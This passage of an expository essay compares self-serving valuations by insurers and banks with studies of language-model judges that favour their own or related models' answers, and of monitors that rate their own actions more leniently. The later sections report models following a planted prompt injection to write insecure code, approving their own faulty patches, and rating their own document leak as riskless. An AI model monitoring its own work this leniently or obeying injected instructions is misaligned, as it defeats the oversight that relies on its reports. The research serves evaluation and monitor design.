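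Hogan, Stein and Stuber (2020), in *Auditing the Fair Values of Investment Securities*, applied the same measure to about 1.3 million valuations by property and casualty insurers from 2012 to 2018. On average, the insurers' values exceeded the consensus by only 0.5 percent of par (the amount the borrower owes when the bond matures). But this average combines overvalued securities that were 16.2 percent too high with undervalued ones that were 16.8 percent too low. About a quarter of the values matched the consensus exactly, and about a third were more than 5 percent away from it.

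So there was little bias overall and a lot of noise. Even the small bias benefited the insurers, because a company whose investments are four times its capital adds 2 percent to its capital by inflating them by half a percent. Among overvalued securities, the excess was larger when the insurer had set the price itself, by an amount equal to 80 percent of the average excess.

The incentive to inflate values should be stronger in a crisis, when capital is scarce. In *Internal Models, Make Believe Prices, and Bond Market Cornering*, Sen and Sharma (2020) studied American life insurers in 2008. They compared credit spreads, the extra yearly return a bond offers over a safe one to compensate for the risk of default. When insurers valued bonds with their own models, the spreads were about 2.2 percentage points lower than those on similar bonds with market prices or brokers' quotes. A lower spread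 means a higher price, and a difference of this size would raise the price of a bond that pays out in five years by roughly a tenth. Sen and Sharma estimated that accurate values would have reduced the industry's regulatory capital by a further $9 billion to $18 billion.

Bonds without a market price may differ from otherwise similar bonds in ways that a researcher can't see, so Sen and Sharma also compared insurers that held the same bond but had bought it at different prices. Regulators allow life insurers to keep most bonds in their accounts at cost, but an insurer has to write a bond down to market value if the borrower's condition seems to have deteriorated permanently. If the bond is now worth 78, an insurer that paid 100 could lose 22 of capital by writing it down, while one that paid 80 would lose only 2.

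Insurers that had paid more for a bond reported higher values for it, but only when they used their own models, and only during the crisis. The effect was stronger at insurers that were short of capital. Greater optimism among the buyers who paid more doesn't explain the timing, because they should have been more optimistic in ordinary years too.

The method requires an asset to have more than one owner, so an insurer can avoid the comparison by buying a bond that nobody else holds. Insurers inflated values more for bonds with few holders. After a rule change made it easier to use internal models, the insurers that relied most on internal models bought more of these bonds. Private equity funds often own whole companies, so there may be no other holder's valuation to compare with theirs.

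Honest owners can also disagree. Berfeld, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?*, compared the values that companies gave for their own debt with those given by the insurers and mutual funds that had bought it. The issuer's value was the highest 19.2 percent of the time, compared with about 3.6 percent expected by chance, and the lowest 20.2 percent of the time. If issuers had been exaggerating in only one direction, they wouldn't have been at both extremes so often. Their high values were more common for debt that was hard to sell. Berfeld and colleagues suggest that difficulty selling matters less to an issuer than to an investor who may need to sell before the debt matures.

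Private lending funds hold loans that rarely trade, and they currently disagree about what those loans are worth. At the end of 2025, different funds' values for the same loan were about five points apart on average, according to PIMCO's *Daily Pricing Is Not Daily Liquidity*. Jang and Kim, as described in Swedroe's *Valuation Discipline in Private Credit*, conclude that some differences arise because lenders have different information about the borrower, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is cheating. Private information makes a lender's estimate useful, but it also moves that estimate away from the consensus.

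### Waiting for the outcome

Some estimates can later be compared with what happened. Researchers can check the calibration of a bank's default estimates this way, as they do with a language model's confidence, and German banks provide an unusually good example.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders absorb the first losses. Banks usually want to hold less capital. Under the traditional rules, a bank needed 8 euros of capital for every 100 euros of an ordinary unsecured company loan, however safe the borrower was. From 2007, international rules called Basel II let banks with approved models use their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

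Supervisors had to approve the models one portfolio at a time, which took years. In the meantime, the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. It estimated the chance of default for both, but the estimate affected its capital only under the new rules. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared the two groups of loans at the 45 German banks that had adopted the new approach.

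| Loans from 2008 to 2012 | Estimate affects capital | Estimate does not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates were too low in all five years when capital depended on them, but when it didn't, they were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. The 2009 recession can't explain the difference, because both groups of loans went through it.

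To account for possible differences between borrowers, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had loans from two of these banks, one under each set of rules. A company's chance of default doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, and in Germany a default on one loan generally counts as a default on all. Yet for the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that didn't.

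Modest differences in the estimates had a large effect on capital, because the formula raises required capital fastest with estimated default risk among the safest borrowers. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06 percent, but the actual rate was 0.53 percent, almost nine times as high. An unsecured loan of 100 euros required 1.9 euros of capital at the banks' estimate, compared with 6.1 euros at the actual rate. In the riskiest quarter, the actual default rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Replacing estimates with actual default rates across all these loans would have raised the banks' capital requirements by about 34.7 billion euros, or 76 percent.

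The underestimates were also larger when banks had more to gain. For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower chances of default than better-capitalised banks, as did banks that earned more of their income from lending. There is no obvious reason for honest forecasting errors to vary with a bank's need for capital.

Supervisors had approved every model, but the banks' estimates were still too low, especially for new loans. In 2010, estimates were too low by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The banks don't seem to have cut their existing estimates when a loan moved to the new rules, which a supervisor could easily have noticed. Loan officers may instead have stopped recording unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's management. The bank would then still be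 using the approved model, but with more favourable information.

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew about the risk and charged customers for it, but left it out of the estimates they gave supervisors. A bank that believed its low estimates should have charged low interest, yet these loans carried higher rates than the others, even to the same company in the same year. The interest figures come from a much smaller sample, however, and Behn and colleagues can't entirely rule out a more innocent explanation for the low estimates. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a company's chance of default, and the most optimistic one offers the best terms and wins the loan. Only the winner's estimate appears in the loan records, so recorded estimates will be too low on average even if the five banks were right on average.

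The evidence doesn't support another possible explanation, that the approved models were too rigid and the banks couldn't update them. If that were the problem, more discretion should have helped. But under a version of the new rules that let banks estimate both how likely a default was and how much they would lose in one, capital requirements tended to be lower and actual losses higher. The difference was too imprecise to be conclusive once the researchers controlled for the bank and the borrower.

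The German evidence is stronger than most because it compares the same bank with itself. Its staff, however much they knew about lending, produced estimates that weren't too low when nothing depended on them. A good record under those conditions is therefore weak evidence that an estimate will stay accurate once money depends on it.

Waiting is risky, since the bank may fail before the evidence arrives. Conclusions about rare events also require many cases. Suppose a supervisor checks a model on 100 of the safest loans. If the true default rate is 0.53 percent and defaults are independent, there is a 59 percent chance that no borrower defaults in a given year, in which case the supervisor would see nothing wrong with an estimate of 0.06 percent. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because they had about 238,000 yearly loan records from all the banks, whereas supervisors examined the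 models separately.

The outcome used to check an estimate may also come from the party that made the estimate. Business Record describes a comparison of what 40 American insurers first set aside for claims with their revised estimates five years later. The insurers had more information by then, but they were still the ones making the estimates. Defaults are harder to disguise than losses, because a bank can delay admitting how little it will recover from a borrower who has stopped paying. When the European Central Bank reviewed 25 German banks in 2013, the banks had to set aside about 3 billion euros more for losses on company loans.

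### When researchers find no bias, or a downward one

In *The curious case of Level 3 instruments*, Glasscock, Harless and Dorminey (2017) found very little evidence that companies showing other signs of earnings management also used Level 3 values to manipulate their results. They suggested that the limited information companies had to disclose about these values might explain this result.

The lack of a link could also be due to poor measures. If half of the variation in each of two measures is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as only 0.2. The usual signs of earnings management are at least that noisy, judging by the trouble with growing companies. Managers may also use one method instead of the other. A manager who has already reached the profit target by raising the value of a Level 3 asset has no need to adjust ordinary accruals, so the two kinds of manipulation needn't occur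 at the same companies.

Other researchers found the opposite bias. IESE's *The conservative bias in asset fair value measurements* (2017) summarises work by Badia, Duro, Peñalva and Ryan on American companies from 2007 to 2014. These companies tended to value their financial assets conservatively when the inputs to a fair value were uncertain, especially if they had knowledgeable investors and leading auditors. The researchers found a similar tendency in the oil and gas reserves that American and Canadian companies report. They argue that investors distrust uncertain values and mark them down, so a company can win back some trust by being cautious.

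These results are easier to reconcile when we consider who would use the valuations. In the formula from Kronenberger and colleagues, the bias grows with readers' willingness to believe the report. Investors who become suspicious of a company's generous valuations can pay less for it, but under a capital rule the bank's estimate goes into a fixed formula, and the result stands unless a supervisor intervenes. The clearest evidence of inflated assets and understated risks comes from insurers and banks that had to meet capital requirements, while the evidence of caution comes from companies that were trying to convince investors.

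That account is plausible, but none of these researchers tested it directly, and their studies also measure different things. The research on caution concerns conditional conservatism, which usually means recording bad news more readily than good news. The research on insurers compares one owner's valuation of a bond with another's. A company could respond quickly to bad news and still value its bonds above the consensus.

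Managers can also set values low so that they can report higher profits later. If the banks that Fiechter and Meyer studied exaggerated their losses in 2008 for this reason, their assets would have looked conservatively valued at the time. An average across companies would combine those banks with others that were simply careful and some that had inflated their values, so it could be close to zero, or below it, even if a large minority of managers were steering their results.

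The research that found caution also contains some evidence of this. According to IESE, companies that only just met or beat their earnings targets were less conservative than the rest. They too had sceptical investors to convince, but a slightly higher value could decide whether they met the target.

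## Do models favour their own answers and those of related models?

A judge may give its own answer a high mark because it is biased or because the answer is good, just as a bank may value its loans highly because it has unusually good borrowers. Self-preference is the extra support a judge gives its own output beyond what the output's quality warrants. Family preference is the same extra support for outputs from other models in the judge's family. Most of the work in measuring either one is establishing how much support the quality warrants.

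### Recognising and preferring

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared one of its own summaries with one by another model or a person, both unlabelled. In some runs it had to say which summary was better, and in others which one it had written. Models often favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers asked every question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the results.

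GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time. The models also tended to prefer their own summaries, and quality can't explain all of this. Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged the same pairs of summaries purely on quality. If GPT-4 preferred its own 70 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 30 percent of the time, and the two figures would add up to 100 percent. The actual figures added up to more than 100 percent, so at least one model in each pair of models was favouring itself, although we can't tell which from the total.

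The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on examples from 500 articles, both were more than 90 percent accurate. Their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation couldn't prove it. A third factor could produce both. For instance, a model's own text might be unusually easy for it to predict, and that ease could make the model more likely both to identify the text as its own and to rate it highly.

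### Earned and unearned preference

News summaries have no correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model is right to prefer its own. If one model solves 90 percent of a set of problems and another solves 50 percent, an unbiased judge should usually prefer the first model's answers, even if the judge is the first model.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, dealt with this by using tasks with gold labels, which are verdicts on quality that researchers can take as correct. The labels came from known answers for mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, and from automated tests for computer code. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers focused on cases where exactly one of the two answers was right.

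Models that were better at a task were generally better at judging answers to it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from Alibaba, was right 97 percent of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time.

These figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 problems on which exactly one answer is right, and the model has the right one on 960. It prefers its own answer on 940 of those, and on 34 of the 40 it got wrong. Of its 974 votes for itself, 940 are correct, or about 97 percent, but it has caught only six of its 40 mistakes. A user can therefore rely on this judge fairly safely to tell which model is better, but not to find its own errors.

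Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to favour their own answers when they were wrong, especially in mathematics and on exam questions. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Equally wrong answers

Self-preference isn't the only reason a model might choose its own wrong answer. If it can't solve a problem, it may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to measure how much of the apparent bias this explained.

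They define bias as how often a judge votes for itself minus how often it deserves to. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let *m* be how often it votes for its own answer in those cases, and *u* how often it does so when its own answer is worse. The judge votes for itself *am* + (1 − *a*)*u* of the time and deserves to win *a* of the time, so:

bias = (1 − *a*)*u* − *a*(1 − *m*)

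The term (1 − *a*)*u* is unearned credit, the share of all cases in which a judge votes for its own inferior answer. The term *a*(1 − *m*) is unrecognised merit, the share in which it does not vote for its own superior answer. For example, a judge might have the better answer in 70 percent of cases (*a* = 0.7) and vote for itself in 90 percent of those (*m* = 0.9) and 60 percent of the rest (*u* = 0.6). Its unearned credit is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and its unrecognised merit is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Its bias is the difference, 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

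A weak model might have the better answer only 30 percent of the time and judge by tossing a coin. It would vote for itself half the time, so its bias would be 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20. That is almost twice the other judge's bias, even though coin tosses don't depend on who wrote each answer.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. Whenever a judge had given a wrong or inferior answer, they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, and had the judge compare that with the same better answer. A judge that is merely confused should vote for both bad answers equally often. Self-preference is the extra probability of a vote for its own:

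extra = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

They applied this to 16 models, repeating experiments from four earlier papers, including those by Chen and Panickssery.

| Judge and task | Chooses its own worse answer | Chooses another model's worse answer | Extra, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
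| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, exam questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| GPT-4, one set of news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On average, 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference disappeared and 10.4 percent remained. The abstract could be misread as saying that 89.6 percent remained. Averaging the results for individual models gives a reduction of 89.6 percent without the four news-summary results and about 93.5 percent with them. The extra support was statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of model and task, and zero or negative in 21.

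The 10.4 percent figure understates how strongly some models favoured themselves, because others leaned against themselves and offset them. Qwen2.5-72B kept almost a third of its apparent bias on exam questions, and Llama 3.3 70B kept more than a third. Larger models again showed the most self-preference. Some of these results come from very few cases, such as Qwen2.5-72B's figure for mathematics, which is based on only 20 wrong answers.

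The news summaries are the most surprising case, since Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference on the same task. With the control in place, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than those of other models. This may overstate their preference for other models' summaries, because the control requires only that both summaries be worse than the same alternative. One could be slightly worse and the other much worse. For GPT-4, the other summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose inferior summaries may have been only slightly worse than the alternative. The result also depends on another model's judgments, since GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

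Roytburg and colleagues checked for such mismatches by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only models of similar overall ability. The results were similar but less precise. The team was less convinced than Chen and colleagues that written reasoning helps. It reduced self-preference in some cases, but the Qwen models often favoured themselves more after reasoning.

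### The same answer, different judges

Another way to separate bias from quality is to have different judges assess the same answer, much as accounting researchers compared different insurers' values for the same bond. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether judges favour models from their own family. It covered four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each judge saw answers from a related model and from other families, but none of its own.

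One judge from each of the four families compared every pair of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). A win earned an answer one point and a tie half a point, so a family that did as well as its rivals would average 0.5.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460 on average. That looks like a bias of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, which looks like no bias.

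But the judges as a group rated Qwen's answers the best and Yi's the worst, and this difference in quality had doubled Qwen's apparent bias and hidden Yi's. The three judges from other families gave Qwen 0.544, and Qwen's own judge gave it 0.620, only 0.076 more. Yi's own judge also scored its family 0.076 higher than the other three judges did, at 0.497 against 0.421.

| Family | Score from its own judge | Its judge's average for other families | Apparent bias | Score from the other judges | Real lift |
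|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

(Rounding explains the small mismatch in the Llama row.) A simple model makes the problem clear:

score = 0.5 + quality + favour

Quality is how far the four judges together rate a family above or below average, and favour is what one judge adds to that. The Qwen judge's score for Qwen is 0.5 + 0.063 + 0.057, and the Yi judge's score for Yi is 0.5 − 0.060 + 0.057. Comparing different judges' scores for the same family isolates favour, whereas comparing one judge's scores for different families mixes it with quality. The lift of 0.076 is a third larger than the favour of 0.057 because favour is measured against an average that includes the family's own judge. The apparent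 bias had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' estimated ability, so it mostly reflected which families wrote the best answers.

Across the four families, the average lift was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Awuni and colleagues compared this with the gaps between neighbouring models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers. In the top ten in May 2026, eight of the nine gaps were smaller than 6.7 points, and the median was 1.09 points. This suggests that the choice of judge could easily matter more than the differences people use leaderboards to find. However, the lift and the gaps measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show that family preference would reorder that leaderboard.

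Two people with training in the field also compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and agreed on 266. Taking their verdicts into account did not reduce the estimated family preference, but their agreement was only moderate, so they may have missed small differences in quality. The result also depends quite heavily on the Qwen judge, without which the average lift falls to 3.7 points.

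The confusion that Roytburg and colleagues identified could still explain part of these results. A Yi judge that chose at random would give every family 0.5. Since the other judges gave Yi 0.421, the random judge would appear to favour Yi by 0.079, almost exactly the measured lift. The real Yi judge contradicted itself in 53 percent of pairs when the order of the answers changed, so it may have had trouble telling them apart. The Qwen result is much harder to explain this way. A Qwen judge that chose at random would have given Qwen 0.5, less than the other judges did, but the real one gave it 0.620.

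The order of the answers had a large effect on all four judges. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, independently, it will contradict itself in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of pairs, which is never more than half. Gemma's judge contradicted itself in 79 percent of pairs. Random error alone can't produce that rate, but choosing the answer shown first about 88 percent of the time would.

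When a judge reversed its verdict on a pair, each answer received half a point, so the pair added nothing to the measured family preference and probably diluted the lift. The lift was 21.1 points in pairs where the judge was consistent, but those pairs may be unrepresentative, and a disproportionate number came from the Qwen judge.

### Why familiar text gets higher marks

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. It can also assign probabilities to the tokens in a text that another model wrote, so researchers can measure how predictable the text is to a model acting as judge. A model's own text is usually predictable to it because it tends to choose likely tokens. The text should also be fairly predictable to related models trained on similar data.

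Awuni and colleagues found a large difference. A judge gave each token in its own family's answers a typical probability of about 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for other families' answers. (These are geometric averages, which are suitable for probabilities that multiply together along a text.)

The researchers then tested whether predictability could account for the favouritism. After controlling for quality, style and length, they found that an answer's odds of winning were about 35 percent higher when the model that wrote it came from the judge's family. When they also controlled for predictability, the figure fell to about 12 percent, a 61 percent reduction in the family effect on the regression's log-odds scale.

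This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61 percent of family preference. Two related models may have learned to write and favour the same kind of answer, such as a short introduction followed by a list, so each would find the other's answers predictable and rate them highly. Predictable text may also be better in ways that the controls missed. The researchers measured predictability only over the first 400 characters of each answer. A more decisive experiment would vary how predictable an answer is to the judge without changing its quality.

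Still, familiarity could plausibly explain much of the evidence. It would account for the link that Panickssery and colleagues found between recognition and preference, and for preferences between models that could not recognise each other as relatives.

### Judges that look at images

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for comparison and once without, giving about 1.3 million scores.

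Some judges give higher scores overall, so the researchers first put each judge's scores on a common scale. Some captions are also better than others, so they then compared the scores that different judges gave to the same model's captions. All twelve models favoured their own captions, with or without the human captions as a guide.

One example was a caption by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that mistook pieces of wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges gave it a lower score than usual, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it full marks, well above its average of 0.76 for its own captions. A familiar style is unlikely to be the only reason, since a model that misreads a picture when writing a caption may well make the same mistake when checking it.

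Preferences among related models were less uniform. Four of the models were built on Qwen language models, and in nine of the twelve possible pairings among them, the judge favoured the other model's answers. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, one that reused parts of it and its training data, and another that learned from captions written by a LLaVA model. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, also strongly favoured each other. The companies don't disclose enough about their training data to explain why. If models can become similar by learning from the same text or from each other's output, knowing who developed each judge isn't enough to tell which judges are independent.

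Koyama and colleagues report how unusual a judge's score was compared with the other judges' scores, which doesn't show how many marks it added. A judge could stand out because it added many marks or because the others agreed closely. One odd judge can also distort the comparison. When the judges had human captions, Qwen2.5-VL appeared to have the weakest self-preference, but its self-preference score nearly doubled when the researchers removed LLaVA-1.5, which had marked it extremely harshly.

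### From open-weight models to frontier models

Most of the models in the experiments by Roytburg and Awuni date from 2024. Open-weight models are convenient for this research because anyone can rerun the same version and read the probability it gives to each token. Developers of closed models often don't provide those probabilities for text the model didn't write, so the familiarity test is hard to repeat on the most capable models.

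A comparison that can't separate quality from favour when applied to Qwen 2.5 will have the same problem with any strong model. But the 6.7-point lift was measured among four families on open-ended English prompts, so it is not an estimate for models released two years later, and it isn't clear whether to adjust it up or down. More capable judges should be less easily confused, but both Chen and Roytburg found that larger models often favoured their own mistakes more.

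More recent models do show self-preference in medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. The researchers calculated:

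self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. For example, the difference is 1.2 places if a model ranks its own answer 3rd and the other judges give it an average rank of 4.2. In simulated consultations with patients, the average difference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

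Confusion can't easily explain this result, because a judge that ranked answers at random would move its own weak answers up and its strong answers down, and here the models with strong answers favoured themselves too. However, there was no gold label, so the comparison shows only that a model ranks its own answers higher than other models do. A doctor might occasionally agree with the model's ranking. The other seven judges also included a relative of each model, so if relatives favour each other, the difference from unrelated judges is larger than the one measured.

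Gold labels are available for recent models in other fields. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges checklists whose items a program could verify, such as whether an answer contains no commas or whether code passes a test. For items that an answer had failed, they counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

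On the coding tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a ratio of about 1.8. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because 97 percent of its verdicts were correct overall. A judge that wrongly passes 0.5 percent of other models' failures and 10 percent of its own has a ratio of 20. GPT-5's own failures were also presumably harder to spot than those of the much weaker models in the comparison. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persisted when they controlled for difficulty, but a ratio this large probably reflects both self-preference and difficulty.

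On the simpler instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, but few were statistically distinguishable from it. On a medical benchmark with more subjective items, GPT-5 overestimated its own performance by about 4 points out of 100 compared with a panel of judges, and across the models self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, if anything, judged their own answers slightly more harshly than those of other models.

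Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also found that the direction of the bias varies between models. They used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given almost identical scores, and counted how often a judge chose its own answer whichever answer came first. From this they subtracted how often the judge chose a given answer when both came from other models. Of 20 models, eight significantly favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear preference. The biases ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.307 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash.

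These results may overstate how much the models differ in fairness. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers lacked some feature that most judges like, such as length, it would often vote against them even if it had no bias about its own work. The researchers tried to remove such effects by subtracting each judge's choices between other models' answers, but that baseline is an average over many styles. It doesn't show how other judges would have voted on the same pairs, which is the comparison that changed the results for Qwen and Yi.

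The evidence that judges favour related models is more mixed than the evidence that they favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points compared with the other judges, but the Qwen judge marked its relatives down by 2.8 points. Awuni and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen, using a similar comparison on a different task.

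Two other projects found no clear family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters and with judges from other families, and found differences of less than 0.04 standard deviations for Llama, Qwen and the Indian model Sarvam. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that uses frontier models as judges, found no strong tendency for them to give their own families lower failure rates. Child-safety answers may leave less room for taste than medical advice or essays, or the models may have been similar enough in quality and style for any preference to be small. Someone who plans to use a judge for a particular task would learn more about its bias by having a few unrelated judges score the same answers than by looking it up in another study.

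## Does a model judge work more leniently when it appears to be its own?

Scores from unrelated judges can show that a model overrates its own answer, but not why. The cause could be something in the text, such as familiar phrasing, or simply that the model appears to have written it. Researchers isolate the second possibility by keeping the work the same and changing only its apparent author. Self-attribution bias means rating the same action more leniently when the conversation presents it as the rater's own. A model could have this bias without preferring its own answers to competing ones, and vice versa.

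### One action in three positions

A conversation with a language model is a transcript of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) used this structure to test how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated an action in three arrangements. In a fresh conversation, the action appeared in the user's turn, with no sign of who had produced it. In a follow-up, it appeared in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn arrangement, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

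One task was to write patches (changes to a program's code) for real software bugs and rate their correctness out of ten. The software's own tests showed which patches worked, so the researchers could calculate the AUROC of the ratings. It was 0.99 in fresh conversations, 0.92 in follow-ups and 0.89 in the same turn. In other words, out of 100 pairs of one working and one faulty patch, the rater put about one pair in the wrong order in a fresh conversation, eight in a follow-up and 11 in the same turn. (These figures come from a single rater, and the paper's text and figure caption disagree about whether it was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.)

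Raising every score by the same amount would have left the AUROC unchanged, but faulty patches gained more than working ones. Part of that difference may come from the scale's upper limit, since a patch that already has nine out of ten can gain only one point. Either way, the user can't correct for uneven inflation as easily as for a constant exaggeration.

In another task, the researchers planted comments in the program's files that seemed to come from its maintainers and asked for insecure code. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that a model reads while it works. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instruction, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared to be its own. The ratio alone doesn't show whether approvals rose from, say, 2 to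 10 percent or from 15 to 75 percent, which would be much more alarming.

In a simulation where models handled a company's email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents nine or ten out of ten for risk in a fresh conversation, but zero when it appeared to have leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. The leniency appears even when the model didn't choose the action. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports that models forced to click on a phishing link then rated the click as 20 percent less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

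Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated insecure code and found no consistent change in the bias. This result covers only one model and one task.

### Why ordinary tests miss the bias

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that people or other models produced. The bias mostly disappeared with such examples. When the rater judged patches from another model, its AUROC was 0.99 even if the patches appeared in its own turn. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written an insecure patch also made little difference. Its average rating out of ten was usually within half a point of the one it gave when told that another model had written the patch.

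So the large effect appeared only when the model had produced the work and the work was shown in its own turn. This suggests that models recognise what they have produced, although the researchers didn't establish how. But some models also judged ready-made actions in computer tasks, such as responding to scam emails, more leniently when the actions appeared in their own turn. With ready-made essays, the average shift ranged from 0.74 points in the essay's favour for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B.

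Suppose a developer lets an agent merge any patch that it rates seven or above. The developer tests this rule on 100 faulty patches from other models, and only two get through. That result is accurate for other models' patches, but the agent will mostly be rating its own, and 20 out of 100 faulty ones might get through when it rates them in the conversation where it wrote them.

The obvious remedy is to move the work to a fresh conversation. This removes self-attribution bias almost by definition, because the researchers measured the bias against ratings from fresh conversations. Those ratings were also accurate, at least for these patches, which is more useful evidence for the remedy. But a fresh conversation doesn't give the model abilities it lacks. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, new instances that reviewed finished code did little better than guessing on harder tasks.

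Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends reviewing code in a fresh context because Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". An engineer at Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, particularly in visual design. Giving the evaluation to a separate agent helped, but that agent was still too generous. In early runs, it found real problems and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. The engineer had to rewrite its instructions several times before it was reasonably strict.

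A small experiment found less benefit from reviewing work in a new conversation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. A review in a new conversation found 27 percent of the errors, while a single review in the original conversation found 28 percent. The fresh review made fewer false complaints, but its overall advantage over the single review wasn't statistically significant. It was clearly better than a second review in the original conversation. The planted errors weren't the model's own, so the findings of Khullar and colleagues would suggest only a small bias here.

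### When a label is enough

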